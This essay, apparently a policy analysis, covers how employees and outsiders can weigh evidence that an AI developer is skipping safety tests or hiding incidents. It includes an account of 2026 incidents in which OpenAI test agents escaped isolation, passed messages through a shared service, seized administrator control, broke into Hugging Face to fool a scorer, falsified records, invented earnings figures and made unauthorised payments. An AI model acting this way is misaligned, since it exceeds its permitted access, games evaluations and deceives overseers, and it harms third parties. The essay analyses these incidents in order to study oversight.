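Medical researchers proposed the same rule for when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it as 1/(1 + B/H). H is the net harm of treating a healthy person, and B is the difference that treatment makes to someone who is ill. For the employee, B is the difference that the step makes if the company really skipped the test.

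The following invented numbers show how the rule works. They measure harm to the company, the public and the employee on one scale.

| Step | C, cost if the concern is false | B, benefit if it is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question inside the company | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Report to an authority | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Go public | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Suppose the employee starts with a 5% probability that the company skipped the test, because most missing tests turn out to have an innocent explanation. That is just enough to justify asking a question inside the company. The employee then finds that the shared folder of test results has no entry for the model. A missing entry is six times as likely if the company skipped the test as if it ran it. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by six gives 6 to 19, or 24%. The employee now has enough evidence to report to an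 authority but not to go public.

Next, the engineer who normally runs the test tells the employee that nobody asked her to run it. If her statement is independent of the missing entry and four times as likely when the concern is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 24 to 19, or 56%. That is above the threshold for all three steps.

Now suppose the employee hears from a colleague instead of the engineer. The colleague also says the test is missing, but he looked in the same folder, so he mostly repeats what the employee already knew. If he is only 1.2 times more likely to say this when the concern is true than when it is false, the probability rises from 24% to 27%, and going public remains unjustified. An employee who mistook him for an independent witness would put the probability at 56% and might go to the press.

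The initial probability matters as well. If it were 1% instead of 5%, the empty folder and the engineer's statement together would raise it to just under 20%, not quite enough for a report to an authority. A developer's record on testing is therefore relevant, and so is how often missing results have turned up elsewhere.

Passing a threshold shows only that a step is better than doing nothing. At 24%, asking a question inside the company has an average gain of about 4 on the invented scale, compared with 2 for reporting to an authority, so the employee should ask first. Reporting to the authority becomes the better choice above 31%, and going public becomes the best choice only above 60%. If the company has already refused to answer, asking again will achieve little. Reporting to the authority then only has to be better than staying silent, and 20% is enough for that.

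People can also weigh the same outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of the disease. If an employee with a family to support rated the harm from a false report to an authority as 20 instead of 10, their threshold for reporting would rise from 20% to 33%.

### When the possible harm is catastrophic

The formula gives strange results when the benefit is enormous. Suppose going public could prevent a catastrophe, so B is 1,000,000 while C stays at 40. The threshold falls to 0.004%, which means that, under the formula, anyone with even the slightest worry about a dangerous model should call a journalist.

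A very low threshold is sometimes reasonable. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, which is highly toxic. But the medical comparison is limited, because a patient has one doctor and a limited number of possible diseases, while a large AI company has thousands of employees, almost any of whom could imagine a way for a missed test to lead to disaster.

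One reason not to raise the alarm on very weak evidence is that people stop listening if employees do so. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested a version of this in a laboratory game with an employer, an employee and a prosecutor. When any report protected the employee from dismissal, employees reported more of the real misconduct. But less productive employees, who were at risk of losing their jobs, also made unfounded claims. Prosecutors responded less to reports, and misconduct did not fall as the researchers had predicted. When employees gained protection only after an investigation confirmed the misconduct, they made far fewer unfounded claims and employers misbehaved less.

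The game exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it treated every report as reasonable on its face, so the legal standard could not filter any out. Including the loss of credibility does not fix the formula by itself. Even if that loss made the harm from a false public alarm a hundred times greater, at 4,000, the threshold would be only 0.4%. Much of that harm also falls on other people who raise concerns later, so someone who expects to report only once may ignore it.

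A better reason for restraint is that an easier step may settle the question. The medical formula applies when no further test is available. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that an available test is worth doing when its result could change the decision. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 24% chance that the company skipped a safety test, and asks a manager for the missing results. Suppose also that the manager could produce them nine times in ten if the company had run the test, and never if it had not. Seeing the results would resolve the concern. Failing to get them would be ten times more likely if the company had skipped the test, and would raise the probability to 76%.

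Asking a manager about the concern works less well when time is short or when asking is dangerous. A model due for release the next morning may reach millions of users before the manager replies. Someone who wants to hide a skipped test could use the warning to alter records or work out who is asking. The employee then has to weigh reporting confidentially to an authority against staying silent.

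B also needs a more careful estimate than in the catastrophic example, because it measures the difference the step makes, not the size of the disaster. If a newspaper story would reduce the chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000,000 by one in ten thousand, B is 100 and the threshold is 29%. The story might make little difference because the model is probably safe anyway, another employee has already reported the problem, or the company would ignore the story.

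The employee also has to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. Here p is the probability that the company skipped the test, and the chance that a skipped test leads to disaster belongs in B. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar double counting in medicine, which occurs when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent.

Even so, nobody can measure a reduction of one in ten thousand. If the true figure were one in a hundred, B would be 10,000 and the threshold would fall back to 0.4%. The harm from a false accusation is also uncertain. It could hurt a careful developer and help a careless one, or lead people to dismiss a later warning that was true. With very large stakes on both sides, the formula can support almost any answer.

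The ranking of the steps is more stable than the percentages. A confidential report to an authority that can demand documents may prevent much of the harm that a newspaper story would, and it does far less damage if it is mistaken. Very high stakes are therefore a good reason to ask or report early, on modest evidence, but a weaker reason to accuse a company publicly while those routes remain open.

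It also helps to require a specific account of the danger: which ability the test would have measured, who could misuse it, and what the recipient could still do. SB 53 similarly protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from catastrophic risk. LawAI worries that this will discourage reporting, because the risks of AI are new and the exact harm is very hard to predict. That objection is fair when the requirement is a legal condition for protection. It is weaker when employees use the requirement only to think through their concerns, because someone who can't say how the missing test might lead to harm can still ask where the results are.

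### What different kinds of evidence are worth

The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the concern were true than if it were false. By that measure, records from the time of the decision are usually the best evidence. If a manager wrote before the release that the team would go ahead without the hacking test, that message has few innocent explanations. An employee should still check whether the plan changed afterwards.

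Test logs are nearly as good, and an entry showing that the test ran can clear the company at once. A missing entry is strong evidence that the company skipped the test if the system records every test automatically and the employee can see all the records. But if the employee cannot see the records of half the tests the company completes, a missing entry is at most about twice as likely when the company skipped the test as when it ran it. That would raise a 5% probability that the company skipped the test to only about 10%.

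The next strongest evidence is a first-hand account from someone who would have taken part in the test. The witness may misremember or hold a grudge, but an investigator can question them and look for supporting records.

Secondhand reports may be more credible than their reputation suggests. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than 2 million internal reports made at over 1,000 publicly traded American companies between 2004 and 2017. In *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), they write that management was 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. They suggest that people report petty complaints about their own treatment but rarely about someone else's. Direct witnesses to serious misconduct may also keep quiet because they were involved in it.

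A manager's decision to substantiate a report does not prove that the report was true. In later experiments, described in *Not just hearsay and rumor* (2024), Stubben, Burris and colleagues found that managers suspect firsthand reporters of self-interest and assume that people pass on other people's concerns only when those concerns are legitimate. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what managers believe about reporters. The size of the gap is also unclear, because the Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) describes secondhand reports in the same data as "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated. The secondhand category also includes people who came across a document by accident, according to the business magazine CFO. An AI company employee who finds a test report on a printer has much better evidence than one who hears a story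 at lunch.

The study is a good reason for a company to look into secondhand concerns, but it doesn't show that a secondhand account of a particular event is more accurate than a witness's. Stubben and Welch presume that firsthand information is more accurate. Before escalating, someone who has only heard that the company skipped a test should find out who first said so and whether that person was in a position to know.

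A test's absence from a system card is weak evidence that the developer skipped it, because the developer may have run the test without reporting it. The absence matters more if the developer reported the same test for earlier models or promised in its framework to publish the result. When the developer is required to publish something, as with the summaries under SB 53, the omission may itself be a departure from its commitments, and anyone can verify it.

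A refusal to answer is usually the weakest evidence. Companies decline to comment because of lawsuits, security or trade secrets, and many would do so even if they had nothing to hide. Readers could learn little about the Critical rating from OpenAI's silence when Nolan asked about it. A refusal is stronger evidence when an honest answer would be easy and safe, for example when a manager won't show a colleague on the safety team a result they are entitled to see.

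### What insiders and outsiders can see

An engineer on the testing team may know within minutes that a test did not run. A board member mostly learns what management chooses to present. Outsiders can try the model and may be able to show that it is dangerous, but they cannot learn from this whether the company tested it.

An early case at OpenAI and Microsoft shows how much the evidence available to a person depends on their position. The companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a public statement of its safety practices, Microsoft wrote that the board's process was meant to review models "in advance of their first release", and that the companies had applied it to GPT-4. A reader would naturally conclude that no member of the public had used GPT-4 before the board approved it.

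*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, the Indian outlet Madhyamam's summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, learned of the testing informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, the company had not initially disclosed that it was testing its chatbot in India.

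Microsoft's statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 could still be accurate if the review took place after the Indian test began. An outsider who compared the statement with the later public launch would have found nothing wrong. The denial is also a reason to be cautious about official replies, since a spokesperson may not have been told the facts.

Teams inside a company often see only their own part of the work, for good reasons such as protecting model weights or information about weapons. Honest people can therefore raise false alarms or miss real problems. A member of the cyber team may think nobody tested a model when an outside contractor tested it under another project name. Or the cyber team and the contractor may each assume the other ran the test, so both truthfully report that they saw no problem even though nobody tested the model.

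Ten people who noticed nothing may provide little reassurance if none of them could have noticed a problem. The best check is to ask who was responsible for a safety test and where that person recorded the result. A board or regulator can do this more easily than an employee, because it can put the same question to every team. But employees often have to supply the first sign. Employees uncovered 17% of 216 fraud cases at large American companies, more than auditors, the media or the financial regulator, according to research that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite.

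### How evidence affects the decision to report

Most research on real workplaces finds that people are more likely to report wrongdoing when their evidence is better. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had seen apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence, if the wrongdoing was serious, and if it affected them directly.

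*When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) describes a later study in which Miceli, Near and two colleagues used 3,288 questionnaires from a military base. Earlier results on evidence had been mixed, so they used a broader measure that covered both physical evidence and whether the observer found the evidence convincing. People with more evidence were again more likely to report. People were also more likely to act when they had relevant expertise, such as a finance specialist who noticed irregular accounts. Because these surveys asked people to describe their own past behaviour, some who had reported a problem may have remembered their evidence as stronger than it was.

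Experiments allow more control, but they usually measure what people say they would do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people and found that personal and workplace factors were more strongly linked to the intention to report than to actual reporting. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies, of which more than half used invented scenarios and only 30 dealt with past events. Its list of 119 factors includes the severity and frequency of the offence but not the strength of the evidence.

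Much less is known about whether stronger evidence makes a report succeed. The hotline data compare firsthand with secondhand sources, not strong evidence with weak. Prosecutors in the laboratory game responded less when reports in general became less informative, but the researchers did not give some employees better proof than others. It is reasonable to expect a report with records attached to do better than one without, but these studies do not measure by how much.

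People with strong evidence may be less likely to speak up if they know that others have it too. Brink, Eller and Gan (2015), in *Reporting Fraud*, asked managers whether they would report a fraud. When the evidence was strong, managers who believed that colleagues also knew felt less personal responsibility and were less likely to report than those who believed that they alone knew. There was no such difference in reporting when the evidence was weak. At an AI company, an obviously missing test may therefore go unreported for longer if a whole team has noticed it than if only one engineer has, unless someone on the team checks whether anybody has raised it.

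## Single incidents and sustained patterns

A single incident of any size justifies asking a question inside the company. It also justifies more serious steps if it caused or nearly caused severe harm, if the developer broke a clear rule, or if someone concealed it. A small or ambiguous lapse justifies those steps only as part of a pattern. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious enough by itself to justify action. It also followed two months of smaller events inside OpenAI, and the leaders who dealt with the last of those events did not grasp what another team had seen in May.

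### When one incident is enough

Waiting for a pattern means accepting at least one more incident. That is reasonable when the incident is a late report, but not when the next one could kill people or release a model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are public. A near miss can be as informative as an accident. If a model escapes its test environment but does no damage, the safeguard has still failed, and the lack of damage may be luck.

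When a developer has promised never to do something, one breach is enough to establish a departure. For example, a single release above xAI's limit on lying was a departure unless an exemption applied. One breach supports a demand to correct that release, but a claim that the company is careless about safety in general needs more cases.

When a developer conceals a lapse, people have less reason to trust the rest of its record. A clean record is reassuring only if the developer would have reported its lapses. An employee who finds that a manager deleted one bad test result has reason to doubt the good ones too. A small lapse that a company hid may deserve more attention than a larger one that it announced. Silence alone is weaker evidence than deliberate concealment, since the company may not have noticed the lapse or may have thought it too minor to publish.

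Waiting makes more sense when a lapse did little harm, it looks like an honest error, and the company corrected it quickly. An example is the evaluation that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024. Careful companies have lapses like that too, so a single one is weak evidence about whether Anthropic is careful. If the same lapse happens again after a company says it has fixed the cause, the repeat should count for more than a new kind of lapse, because it suggests that the fix didn't work.

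Disputed readings of a framework can also form a pattern. OpenAI may have been sincere in how it read its rule on misalignment safeguards, and one reading in a company's own favour proves little. If honest readings favoured the company half the time, the chance of five in a row favouring it would be 3%. But critics mostly publicise the readings that suit the company, so a fair count has to include the others, such as OpenAI's cautious cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex.

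### SB 53's reporting deadlines

SB 53 requires developers to report single critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the purpose is to track severe or high-risk events and address them in time.

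The report can be short, but it has to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify missing the deadline.

Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly may have longer to report an incident than one that monitors them well. If an incident happens in June and nobody notices until September, the report is due in September or October. The law also doesn't say whose knowledge counts, and an engineer may see an event weeks before anyone with authority realizes it might be reportable.

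A developer does not have to notify the Office of Emergency Services of incidents that each fall short of the definition, even if there are many of them and together they may suggest that it is not following its framework. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed. Readers will learn roughly how many incidents the industry reported, but not whether one company was responsible for most of them.

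Developers can look for patterns themselves. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources the company may use to assess risk. Such an investigation into a series of lapses could lead OpenAI to reassess a model, provided someone has recorded them as a series.

### How small lapses add up

Suppose a sound company has one minor lapse a year on average. If lapses occur independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any number of them in a year. With an average of λ, the probability of exactly k lapses is

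P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

If a company averages one lapse a year, the chance of three or fewer in a given year is e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or 98.1%, so the chance of four or more is 1.9%. Four lapses in a year would be surprising, even if each had a reasonable explanation.

The result depends heavily on the normal rate of lapses. If the company now has more models and monitors them more closely, it might record two lapses a year even if it is sound. The chance of four or more in a year then rises to 14%, which is high enough that an outsider should ask about the lapses before accusing anyone.

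The 1.9% figure is the chance that a sound company would have this many lapses, not the chance that the company is sound. The chance that it is sound also depends on how likely a careless company would be to have the same record. If a careless company averages four lapses a year, it will have four or more in a year 57% of the time, so the record is about 30 times as likely from a careless company as from a sound one. Doubling both averages to allow for the extra models and monitoring reduces this ratio to about seven.

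Someone who watches several companies will also see more bad years by chance. If five sound companies each average one lapse a year, there is a 9% chance that at least one will have four or more in a given year. A journalist who writes only about the worst of the five would overstate the evidence.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because one fault can produce many incidents. If a misconfigured server lets fifty AI agents onto the internet, that is closer to one lapse than to fifty. An investigator should group incidents by cause before counting them, and treat the size of each group as part of its severity.

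A simple count also gives a late report the same weight as a break-in. A running total of severity scores avoids this. Statisticians call it a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and factories have long used it to detect machines slowly drifting out of adjustment. Each quarter, a reviewer adds the scores for new lapses to the total and subtracts an allowance for the lapses a sound company would have. The total never falls below zero.

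Take an allowance of 1 and an alarm at 3:

| Quarter | Severity score | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 + 3 − 1 | 3 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth quarter. A rule that required a score of 4 in a single quarter would not have triggered an alarm all year.

The floor at zero prevents a company's good record from masking a serious decline later. If the total could go negative, a year without lapses would take it to −4, and the four quarters in the table would then raise it only to −1.

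The choice of allowance matters just as much. With an allowance of 2, the same scores end the year at a total of 1. A larger allowance may be right if the company runs far more tests than before, but it is wrong if the only reason is that people have become used to the lapses.

### How organisations get used to warning signs

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers first found damage to such a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, though the design was supposed to prevent it. They analysed the damage, concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, and classed the risk as acceptable. As more shuttles returned safely with damaged seals, the damage came to seem normal.

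The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that NASA had redefined what counted as safe in a series of small steps, each of which seemed reasonable given the one before. In her account, managers had largely followed the safety rules, though many people had assumed they knowingly broke them to keep to their schedule. She also used the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of work kept people from seeing information held elsewhere, even when nobody was hiding it.

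Vaughan's critics think her account lets the managers off too lightly. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures below those of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers withdrew the advice. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause a loss of life, so he, at least, had not come to see the damage as normal. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had blamed culture for what was an exercise of power, since people with authority had overruled people with knowledge.

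Studying a disaster also makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Many organisations tolerate anomalies for years without an accident, but few people write about those organisations. Vaughan's study can explain how Challenger's managers came to accept a danger, but a single case doesn't show how often tolerating anomalies leads to harm.

The dispute affects what an employee of an AI company should do. If people have honestly become used to a problem, the employee can help by setting out the whole series of events and asking whether anyone would have accepted the latest one a year ago. If managers understand the danger and are overruling their staff, another memo to them will achieve little, and the employee has to take the concern to someone above them.

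### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes several warnings. In May 2026 the company was training AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through tasks on their own. Some of them faced tasks they could not complete with what they had. They began leaving one another notes in a shared service meant only to supply them with software, and some reached the internet, which they should not have been able to access. An internal team noticed both behaviours around 26 May.

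OpenAI had discovered other unauthorised behaviour on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. One model used an exposed access key without permission to look for earnings figures. When it couldn't find them, it made them up. Another uploaded a file to the internet without asking the user, so that it could cite the file in its answer.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed its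 cyber tests on 7 July.

Within a day, agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

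OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not recognise that the agents had built a message board, or why this mattered. Yet one team had seen message-board activity in May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June. This resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy. The decision of 27 June looks more like normalisation. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a common problem in all current frontier models, and staff who expect agents to cheat may not recognise when the cheating has become an attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that California's attorney general blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which is closer to Perrow's explanation. The published timeline doesn't settle which account is right, because it gives the decision of 27 June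 without the reasoning behind it.

A rule for single incidents would have called for a pause on 27 June. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation, and their coordinated activity on the network clearly violated that restriction. Stopping one test for a few days would have caused little disruption. The case for a pause was stronger by 5 July, since agents had taken control of a company system. OpenAI acted that day, but it restarted the tests before it understood how the agents were cooperating.

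A running total could have raised the same alarm, but only for someone who knew about all the events. Suppose a reviewer added points for each event, subtracted an allowance of 1 each month, and set the alarm at 3. If the late May sighting scored 2, the June alert 2 and the compromise found on 5 July 3, the total would be 1 in May, 2 in June and 4 on 5 July. Someone who knew only about the July event would have a total of 2 and no alarm. If the reviewer also gave a point to each of the two incidents that OpenAI discovered on 25 May, the total would reach 3 and trigger the alarm by the end of May.

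These scores are invented, and they are easy to choose once the outcome is known, so a company has reason to set its scale and alarm threshold in advance. In hindsight, OpenAI accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

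OpenAI has since adopted something close to a single-incident rule. When its monitors raise a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity.

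### What outsiders knew, and when

Outsiders could not have applied either rule before the attack. The table shows what OpenAI and the public knew at each date and the action the evidence supported.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What outsiders knew | Action supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen the notes and the internet access | Nothing | Log the event and ask who is responsible for it |
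| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were active on the network | Nothing | Pause the test |
| 5 July | Agents had gained control of a shared service | Nothing | Keep tests paused, tell senior leaders |
| 16 July | Not yet aware of its own role | An AI agent of unknown origin had attacked Hugging Face | Investigate the attack, with no ground yet to suspect OpenAI |
| 21 July | Its models were responsible | The same, from OpenAI's announcement | Ask OpenAI for records, on the strength of one incident |
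| 26 August | The warnings since May | The same, from OpenAI's report | Ask about the pattern as well as the attack |
| 4–5 September | It had known about a further episode for weeks | Agents had written thousands of posts on a German wiki | Ask what else remains undisclosed |
| 16 September | More incidents than it had published | Six further incidents | Ask for a full log and the number of runs |

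Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and promptly announced this the next day.

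SB 53 may not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, so the attack would probably qualify as a critical safety incident only under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers. METR found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their work and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed one, because the state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports.

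In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI's and that the company acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

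OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The first point is reasonable. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. The second point is a poor reason for silence, because an event that resembles earlier ones is evidence that the behaviour is recurring, and outsiders need to hear about it to judge how often.

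On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and published a framework for future disclosures. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that it also began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The framework gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These priorities are useful for researchers, but they may exclude a familiar lapse that keeps happening. OpenAI warned that its reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

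Further disclosures again changed what was known about June. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest all took place in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. This happened on 26 June, the same day that agents first gained control of the shared service.

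An outsider who counted incidents by publication date would see few in June and an alarming number in the autumn. Sorted by the date they happened, the same incidents suggest that the problem was already widespread before the attack. Both dates are useful, because the dates of the incidents show when the models' behaviour worsened, and the delay before publication shows how well the company was monitoring the models and how open it was.

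### Incidents at other developers

Other developers have had this problem too. Anthropic has reported incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

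If Google and Meta are among METR's cases, insiders there can't treat a shorter public list of incidents as proof that their own company is safer. An industry-wide total also doesn't show that OpenAI is typical. To compare the companies, an investigator would need to know what each counts as an incident, how many tests it runs and how much of that activity it monitors. The investigator would also need to consider severity, since an agent breaking into another company is more serious than one cheating by finding a shortcut inside its own test, because the break-in harms someone who never agreed to take part.

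OpenAI's complaint to the Associated Press that California had singled it out is partly fair, because if escapes are common, one minor escape is little evidence about OpenAI in particular. The argument is weaker for the attack, since other companies' problems do not excuse restarting a test before understanding why agents had taken over a system. California also alleges at least 80 incidents, while OpenAI's page lists 19, though the two counts may be based on different definitions.

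### Whether counting incidents punishes candour

A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents, and if it publishes them, its critics will have more incidents to count. If each report adds to a total that can trigger an inquiry, the safest course for the company is to monitor less closely or publish less. The attack on Hugging Face would still have become public because the victim noticed it, but the wallet payment might not have.

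METR acknowledged this worry in its own report, writing that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this had influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, although it stood by its conclusions. The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own response to the earlier warnings, and had the right to redact non-public information. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A developer that expects every finding to count against it could offer much narrower access next time.

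One remedy is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of activity that could have revealed them. Suppose one developer monitors 900,000 agent runs and finds 18 incidents, while another monitors 100,000 and finds 4. The first found more incidents, but its rate is 20 per million monitored runs, compared with 40 for the second. The adjustment also rewards monitoring, because each additional monitored run without an incident lowers the developer's rate.

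The runs have to be comparable. OpenAI switches off some safeguards when it measures hacking ability, and it found that models in these tests were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the setup and instructions of its public products. A developer that runs many such tests should expect more escapes than one that mainly monitors office assistants. The adjustment also depends on figures the developer supplies, so outsiders need some way to check them. It suits minor lapses better than grave ones, since the tests OpenAI ran safely did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

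Concealment should have a separate score, based on how long the company knew about an incident before telling anyone who needed to know. Similarly, American pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but this protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. This gives pilots a reason to admit mistakes and still lets the regulator punish serious misconduct.

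By this measure, OpenAI's incidents look different. It disclosed the Hugging Face attack one day after connecting it to its own models. It discovered the wallet payment in September and disclosed it by mid-October, so most of the delay came from weak monitoring. It disclosed the invented earnings figures in September, 114 days after discovering them in May. The wiki episode counts most heavily against the company, even though the agents did far less damage there than at Hugging Face, because leaders knew about it and outsiders had to reveal it.

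## Raising a concern inside the company

An employee who suspects that the company is departing from its safety commitments should usually raise the concern internally first, because colleagues can often check the facts and fix a real problem sooner than outsiders can. But this is enough only if the company can answer before the harm happens. California law and the companies' own policies allow a month or more for many replies and set no deadline for others, so the employee may have to set an earlier deadline.

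Suppose the employee who found no result for a required hacking test now files a formal report instead of asking a manager.

### Who may file a report

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to create anonymous reporting processes, among other things. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, gives the history in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

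SB 53 now requires large developers to offer covered employees such a process. According to the text on FindLaw, these employees may report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules, including the duty to follow a published framework. The employee can therefore report the missing test without showing that it puts more than fifty people at risk.

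It is unclear which employees the law covers. LawAI notes that "covered employee" could mean anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the definition leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. This gap is serious because developers often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

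OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets more people report, and on more subjects. It covers interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and they may raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. This definition is stricter than SB 53's standard for the internal channel, but an empty results folder would probably satisfy both.

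An anonymous report can still reveal who wrote it. If only four people can open a results folder, a report that the folder is empty must come from one of them. LawAI warns that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata of reports sent through its hotline, the Integrity Line, but this doesn't help if the contents identify the author. Leaving out details is safer for the employee, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report. One compromise is to quote the clause that requires the test, name the model and ask for the test log, without describing the folder.

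### Who investigates it

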